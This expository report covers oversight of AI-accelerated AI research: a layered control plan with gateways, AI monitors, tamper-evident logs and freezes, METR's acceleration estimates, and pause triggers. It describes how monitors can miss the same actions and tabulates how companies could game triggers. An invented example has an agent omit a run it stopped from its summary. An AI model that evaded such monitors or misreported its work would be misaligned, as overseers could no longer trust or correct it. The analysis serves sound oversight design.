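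1. **Risk tiers.** Before a project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect the AI to take by risk. Routine work can go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse needs a written case and human approval. Examples are changes to the training process for the next model, or to the tests that will judge it.
2. **Gateway.** The research model works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and can affect the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It allows only operations that people have approved in advance, and it can stop any action immediately.
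3. **First monitor.** An AI model from the same company checks every action before it happens.
4. **Second monitor.** A model from a different company must approve everything that isn't routine, and it checks samples of the routine work. It reports to an external review panel.
5. **Protected record.** The gateway, and not the research model, writes every action to a tamper-evident record. Someone outside the company holds a copy.
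6. **Freeze.** Any of the monitoring systems can freeze a run on its own judgment. Only a human member of the external panel can release it.
7. **Successors.** A person must always approve the creation or promotion of a new model.

The external panel reports to a new government body and can do so without going through the company's board. The plan also includes another monitor with a supervisory role, internal and external auditors, a team to review difficult cases, and procedures for whistleblowers.

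The proposal addresses all three ways a record can fail. Tamper-evident storage exposes alteration, the outside copy survives if the original is deleted, and the gateway makes omission much harder. In the invented example of Model C, the agent's proposal would have counted as a change to the next model's training and so needed a written case and the second monitor's approval.

The rule on freezes deliberately lets a machine stop the work but allows only an outsider to restart it. *Falsifiable Release Gates* has a similar rule, under which a system may tighten its own policy but needs a person's approval to loosen it. Under both rules, a software fault is more likely to halt research than to let something dangerous through.

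The drawback of freezing runs is false alarms. Anthropic's live monitor blocked roughly 700 agent decisions a day in August. Blocking one action is much milder than freezing a run, but if even one block in a hundred led to a freeze, the panel would have about seven freezes to resolve every day and would need technical staff on call around the clock. Without them, members might start to release runs without looking closely, and the company would have a strong reason to make its monitors less sensitive. In the software pipeline with the silent failures, the human effort of approving changes did not fall by itself.

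Ginns and colleagues assessed the structure against five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that researchers had already seen in experiments, and judged that it would have stopped three of them before they took effect. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they were judging their own design, which nobody has built. Five cases are also too few to estimate how often it would fail. The test would be more convincing if an independent team chose the incidents and tried them on a working gateway.

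### What the proposal depends on

The second monitor requires rivals to cooperate, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a company would agree to this or that the law would compel it. The monitor would have access to every important change to the training process, which is what a developer least wants a competitor to know. Running the monitor on the developer's own computers would keep that information in-house, but the rival would then have to hand over a valuable model. The rival is unlikely to lend its best internal model, so the second monitor may often be less capable than the system it checks.

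Even willing rivals might add less protection than the plan suggests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that using a different verifier doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of dangerous actions will get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, the full 10 percent will, and the second monitor will add nothing. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is probably in between. The company could measure it in sabotage drills by recording which staged attempts get past both monitors.

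The government body at the top of the structure doesn't exist. Without it, the review panel would have no legal power, much like today's invited evaluators, whose access the company can end. Creating the body would take legislation, and Congress has not passed even the more modest audit bills. The panel would also need secure funding and appointments that the company doesn't control. Otherwise, the only people with the right to release a freeze could be people who depend on the company.

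The copy held outside creates a security risk of its own. A full record of how a company builds its models would be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and a thief would now have two places to attack. How serious this is depends on what the outsider holds:

| Held outside the company | What a thief would get | If the company destroys its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints only | Almost nothing | The overseer can prove that records are missing, but can't read them |
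| An encrypted copy, with the key kept elsewhere | Nothing readable without the key | The overseer can recover them with the key |
| A readable copy | Everything | The overseer can read them at once |

An encrypted copy is the best compromise for most records, as long as the company isn't the only one with the key. Unlocking it could require any two of three parties, such as the company, the panel and a court. The panel and the court could then open the records if the company refused, but neither could do so alone.

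Encryption can weaken with age, however, and a thief can keep a stolen copy until someone learns to decrypt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Records that must stay secret for ten years should use it from the start. Whoever holds the fingerprints should also recalculate them with a newer hash function before the old one becomes unsafe, while the original records are still available to check.

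A company can start sending out fingerprints without a rival's help or a new government body. For example, on the day it published a redacted safety document, it could give California a fingerprint of the full version. SB 53 requires the company to keep the unredacted information for five years, and officials could check at any time in that period that it still had the same version.

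## Measuring how much AI is speeding up the research

An overseer with trustworthy records can calculate the acceleration factor itself instead of relying on the company's figure. The calculation is a single division, but choosing which quantities to divide and deciding how much of the result to attribute to AI are much harder.

### From test scores to a factor of 1.9

The measurement has five steps, shown here with invented numbers:

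1. **Choose an index of capability.** The index gives every model a score, so progress can be measured in points a year.
2. **Fit the earlier pace.** A straight line through the older models' scores rises 12 points a year.
3. **Fit the recent pace.** A line through the newer models' scores rises 22.8 points a year.
4. **Divide.** 22.8 ÷ 12 = 1.9.
5. **Ask how much of the change AI caused.** The pace has risen by 0.9 times its old level. If AI caused 80 percent of that, it added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18.

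The last step assumes that the effects of the causes add up, so that without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the old one. That is true only if the other causes would have worked just as well without AI. If one of them is a new training method that helps mainly because agents can run thousands of experiments with it, part of the gain depends on both causes, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace.

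The first step needs an index because the best models soon get nearly everything right on any single test, which then stops being useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests using item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent of the time when it is two units higher. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

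Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

Dividing one rate of progress by another makes sense only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this condition does not hold for another popular measure, METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems shows that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore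 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would seem to improve faster while moving through the easier range, even if the research behind them had not changed.

The analyst must also choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI has tried seven, including a straight line, two lines that meet at a break, and several curves that bend gradually. A gradual curve has no single earlier pace, so the speedup factor depends on which periods the analyst compares.

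Small errors in the two paces can change the ratio a lot. If the earlier pace is between 10 and 14 points a year and the recent one is between 20 and 26, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 (20 ÷ 14) to 2.6 (26 ÷ 10).

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Besides holding about fifteen interviews, the team saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used in each area. It also saw headcounts, staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

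| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, since October 2025 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects how far the scores scatter around the lines, while the range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the analysis. The bottom of that range means hardly any acceleration. The central estimate means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project thought the doubling likely.

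METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. All these figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability at messier work. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such capabilities are getting harder to measure in public models as well.

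METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the share were 50 percent, AI would have added 0.45 to the pace rather than 0.72. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

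Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding of rapid progress could alarm regulators, but it could also attract investors, so it doesn't count as an admission against the company's interest.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's strongest evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The main findings therefore differ in how much of each a reader can test:

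| Finding | What a reader can do | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | Fit other lines to the published graph | The scores themselves, mostly from internal tests |
| Faster growth in computing isn't the cause | Compare outside estimates of training compute | Anthropic's actual figures |
| AI caused about 80 percent of the change | Redo the arithmetic with another share | METR's reasons, which Anthropic redacted |
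| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | Wait and see whether progress continues | The analysis of bottlenecks, also redacted |

Publishing everything would have let other experts debate how to interpret the redacted evidence. It would not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

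In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph with several other lines. The scores fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from a single increase in model size. METR rejected the idea that there was *only* a jump, and dprkay accepts this.

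Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no change of pace otherwise. Adding the recent internal models, which no outsider can test, rules out that explanation. It also raises the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for an earlier Haiku model, to about 1.9.

### Did AI cause the speedup?

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index of AI capabilities grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup, which came around when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

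nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic's speedup is the same event arriving late. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own models show no change of pace until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI had since caused a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times.

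This could also help explain why METR's factor falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. If OpenAI had already sped up during the earlier period, the earlier pace would be higher and the factor lower. In the invented example, raising the earlier pace from 12 points to 16 cuts the factor from 1.9 to 1.4.

nostalgebraist's objection is the best one to METR's attribution that an outsider can make from public data. It is strongest for late 2025, when METR itself thought other causes had played a part. It is weaker for the months since, because METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit. The two explanations also predict different things. If Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning, its pace should settle at about double. If AI is driving the change, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless some shortage gets in the way. Another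 year of scores would help to tell them apart.

### Eight times as much code

Some researchers study the research work instead of the finished models, estimating researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done. In a 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day.

Amdahl's law limits the uplift to 2 if coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Under those conditions, total code output could also at most double, however fast coding became. Anthropic's output rose eightfold, so its researchers must be using more code for each piece of research, perhaps by running more experiments or building more tools.

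Kwa therefore uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code always helps but each addition helps less. If M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

> uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

He then varied the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can take the place of other research work. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning.

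| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes, partly by coincidence. The effect of σ cancels out when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that.

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. At 30 percent the formula gives 1.9, and at 70 percent it gives 4.3. An overseer could replace this guess with a measurement if it had records of how staff spent their time before AI.

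The code may also have become wordier. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is 4.4 times. A version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

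Kwa thinks wordiness explains only a small part of the rise. Output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The note is best read as one researcher's argument, and it shows clearly which records would improve it.

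### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

An uplift of 2.5 is compatible with Anthropic's claim that its research was not yet moving twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speedup is the uplift raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and research moves twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5.

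Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling, and arrived at a much bigger number:

> Capabilities improve twice as fast, but training compute doesn't grow any faster → methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast → if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must be speeded up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times → good ideas also run out faster, so the uplift today may need to be about 10

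The same doubling implies an uplift of 3.5 under one set of assumptions and 10 under another. Claims about uplift can't be compared with claims about the pace of progress until someone states how they convert one into the other.

### Asking the staff

Cotra noticed that her figure of 10 is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match deserves little weight. In March, staff had given a median of 4, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong even that claim is. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be as happy as it is now if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's writer thought this very unlikely.

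People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff now have more practice with AI and much stronger models than those programmers had, so the size of their error may be different. In a larger survey, METR (2026) asked people in three different ways how much value they got from AI tools, and also how much they were spending on them. According to Kwa, respondents reported an average uplift of around 2.

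A randomised trial avoids the problem by timing people on tasks with and without AI. METR began a second one in August 2025, but its results became unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people accurately when they ran several agents at once. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial's estimate of the speedup is likely too low.

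A company could avoid some of this by assigning tasks at random to its own employees, who would have less freedom to choose. It would have to accept slower work on the tasks done without AI.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Another measure is pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on opinions or benchmark scores. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5), and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

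*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026, reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

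In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so high largely because the earlier pace was so slow, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but through later training rather than pretraining. If loss had been falling by 0.044 a year, which is still slow, the same recent progress would give a factor of 3.5.

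gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human work that had piled up behind an obstacle all took effect within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but argues that it's the explanation other theories have to beat. The timing fits well, and the loss figures alone give no reason to prefer AI as the cause.

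Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Companies sometimes change their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its own between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from, say, 0.90 to 1.00, because each token carries more of the text. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would hide some early progress and make the later speedup look bigger. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

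The greatest weakness of loss as a measure is that it doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026) raised the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

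Capability indexes don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which METR published in a note on December 5. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a better predictor doesn't always get a correspondingly higher test score. METR says the note had less review than its usual research.

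Even with these faults, the loss record is useful to an overseer. It provides the same test for every model, and that test doesn't run out of hard questions as quickly as a benchmark does. It is most informative when used to track one company's models over time, alongside a capability index and a record of when the company changed its methods.

### Better products and better improvers

All these measures can show that models are getting better faster, but none directly tests whether a new model is better than the old one at *improving* models, which recursive self-improvement requires. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found the same gap in published research. They read 114 studies from a search frozen in October 2026, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Because these are research papers, many of them about agents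 that revise their own prompts, tools or memory, the results don't reveal what frontier developers do internally.

Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about the product (the final system is better) from claims about the process (the method of improvement works repeatedly, or is itself improving). The evidence for the first kind was much better:

| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
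| Tested the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it, on a broad definition | 90 percent |
| Tested it on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes | 60 percent |
| Ran the whole process again at least twice and tested the results | 22 percent |

A person independently coded a random sample of the studies and got lower figures for the last two rows, 45 and 14 percent. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but in both counts repeated runs were much less common than the other item. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether a good result came from a reliable method or from luck.

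Testing a system on its development tasks can give very misleading results. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

Twenty-six studies claimed that the improver, the part of a system that proposes changes, had itself become better. Twenty-three reported some related comparison, but only four ran a fair one. A fair comparison, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test, gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then tests what each produces. The equal start matters because a later improver usually works on a system that earlier rounds have improved. It may get a better final result only because it began further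 ahead, or a worse one because earlier rounds had already made the easy improvements.

A developer could run a swap test on its own models. It would give Model A and Model B copies of the same small, partly trained model, with equal computing power and time, and have an outside evaluator test the results on tasks that neither had seen. Repeating the test several times would show how much the results depended on luck. Anthropic already does something similar by giving each new Claude model the same task of speeding up training code. The rise from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup is good evidence that the models have become better at that one job, but a swap test would have to cover more of the research, including the choice of what to try. It would test the recursive part of the claim directly, but it could not replace METR's estimate of AI's share, because it compares one model with another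 and not with people working alone. The main limit is that repeating a full training run several times for a measurement is too expensive, and gains on small models don't always carry over to large ones.

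## Deciding when the research must pause

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this did not require anyone to stop work, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached its own threshold. A measurement can trigger a pause only if a company or a law has specified in advance which result stops which work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree on the danger but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

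### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that turns a finding into an action. The one in this table is invented, for a company whose agents write most of its training code:

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable condition | People reviewed less than 60 percent of the agents' changes to training code last month | Staff argue about whether things are bad enough |
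| Named decision-maker | The head of an outside review panel | Everyone waits for someone else to act |
| Deadline | Five working days after the figures arrive | Research carries on while the inquiry drags |
| Required action | Agents lose permission to change training code | The company responds with a memo |
| Condition for restarting | The share has stayed above 70 percent for two weeks | The pause ends when the commercial pressure gets too strong |

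The share needed to restart the research is higher than the share that triggers a pause. Otherwise, a company hovering around 60 percent would keep stopping and starting.

If the measurement is uncertain, the condition must also specify which estimate to use. METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that stops work at a doubling would have applied if it used the top of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate or the bottom. Using the top may cause the company to pause unnecessarily, while using the bottom exposes the public to the risk that work continues after the true figure has passed the threshold.

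The deadline needs a default outcome in case the decision-maker does nothing. Under one proposed US testing framework, a company could have released its model if the government's testers ran out of time. It is safer for the pause to begin automatically unless the decision-maker gives written reasons against it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's plan also favours pausing, because a machine can freeze a run but only a member of the external panel can unfreeze it.

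### Thresholds and checkpoints

Most thresholds describe what a model can do. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson instead asks which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards, and how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement. A threshold based on configuration might, for example, separate a model that can only suggest changes to its successor's training code from one that can make the changes and start the training run.

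The institute expects self-improvement to come from many small gains in models, tools and the software connecting them, rather than one breakthrough. If that's right, perhaps no single model will look alarming, which is a good reason to watch how a company connects its models as well as what each can do. The institute is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies to identify thresholds that people can act on.

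Dario Amodei proposed a different approach, pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He defines pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Bodkin and colleagues describe his proposal as a set of capability checkpoints, which are levels of ability at which safety work has to catch up.

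Amodei relies on embedded evaluators for verification and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that embedding evaluators was the only part of the plan Anthropic committed to. The other steps depend on rivals and governments.

### Fourteen days before a model can help build the next

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For the law, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90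 days, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. If it had to wait 14 days before using each model for capabilities research, it could still use the model for 76 days, or 84 percent of the time between models. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none.

The actual slowdown would be even smaller than these figures, because the previous model can keep working in the meantime. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster than the old one does, waiting 14 days loses about 1.4 days of progress at the old pace. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the offer. He imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits would total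 only 84 days.

The wait is more useful as time for testing. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 took ten business days, which fits exactly into two weeks. But Anthropic's commitment sets only a length of time, so if the tests found something alarming on day 13, the company could still put the model to work on day 15 under it. The wait should end only when an evaluator has reported and someone has dealt with the findings.

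Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. So a leading developer can delay a major training run without an incident forcing it to, but Anthropic did so at its own discretion and could decide differently next time. Amodei still regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

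### A cap on computing power

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed two related limits. According to Bodkin and colleagues, one would cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and the other would require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

A cap on computing power limits only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. If a cap held computing power constant while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the yearly gain would be threefold, and a company would need two years to reach ninefold. In practice it would probably take longer, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve efficiency.

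A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Pachocki proposes measuring this by perplexity, the figure behind OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss. Kaplan explains that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

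This is close to a complete trigger, but it has no independent party to make the decision. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks and that each company would measure loss on its own private code.

The spacing of the limits matters too. If they were 0.03 apart, OpenAI would have taken about 16 months to get from one to the next at its pace before February 2026, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put at 0.022 a year. At the later pace of 0.156 a year, it would take ten weeks. Safety researchers would have to reach a new milestone that often, or the company would have to wait for them.

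Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he published for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's index. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit of 0.89 would have had these effects:

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
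| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that companies can change a model's measured loss by changing how they train it or the format of the test. Companies usually want their models to look good on benchmarks, but a limit on loss gives them a reason to make a model look worse, for example by saving some of the code in its training data for a later stage. His third objection is that companies would respond to a limit by expanding reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

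Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and the limit could slow progress less than this because companies would put more effort into the later stages of training.

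Pachocki's proposal is still worth developing, because halving the pace would give overseers a lot of extra time. An outside evaluator could fix some of its problems by testing every company's model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't matter. But this would not account for gains from reinforcement learning.

### Verifying the triggers and gaming them

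| Trigger | Who could verify it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration (Jackson) | An auditor, from permission lists and action logs | Divide the work between two systems, so that neither crosses the line alone |
| Capability checkpoint (Amodei) | Embedded evaluators, by testing the models | Make little effort to bring out a model's full ability |
| Waiting period (Amodei; Lifland and colleagues) | Embedded evaluators, from logs that name the model behind each agent | Say that the model doesn't advance the frontier, or that its work is safety research |
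| Cap on computing power (Lifland and colleagues) | An inspector with electricity readings and the company's own job records | Label capabilities research as safety or product work |
| Limit on perplexity (Pachocki) | An evaluator with a secret test text | Make the pretrained model look worse, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |

The waiting period is the easiest of these to verify, since it mostly requires checking dates. It is also the only one Anthropic has put into practice, though its version is very short.

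According to oaoage, Kaplan would rather use several measures together, covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If work must stop when any measure crosses its limit, a company has to game all of them to avoid a pause, whereas gaming one is enough if work stops only when all of them cross. The first rule also makes false alarms more common.

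### What a comprehension audit tests

The triggers above all depend on the speed or power of the AI, but Bodkin and colleagues propose one that depends on whether staff understand the research. In a comprehension audit, the staff responsible for a piece of research must show an independent auditor, without AI help, that they understand it. If they can't, any work that depends on that research has to stop. Bodkin and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the idea that oversight becomes meaningless below some minimum level of understanding, and add the audit procedure and the consequences of failing it.

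The auditors examine one contribution at a time, such as the invented change to Model C's training recipe. The staff responsible for it must understand it collectively, so one person may explain the code and another the experiments. How deeply they must understand it depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers | What auditors might ask about Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, what the software does, and how the team worked | What did the new settings change, and why did the agent stop one run early? |
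| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | How far did the honesty score fall, and over how many runs? |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Nobody has to explain why more mathematics made the model less honest |

Researcher 14 read the agent's summary but not the code, and the summary left out the run the agent stopped. Unless a colleague knew more, the team would probably fail on the first tier.

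### The oral examination

The auditors need expert technical knowledge, so they begin with training similar to a new employee's. They follow the company's research and choose what to audit, partly at random and partly by looking for signs of trouble. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. Once they notify the team, the meeting must happen before anyone has time to fill gaps in their knowledge. If it doesn't take place by the deadline, the auditors record "unable to assess" and the contribution goes on hold.

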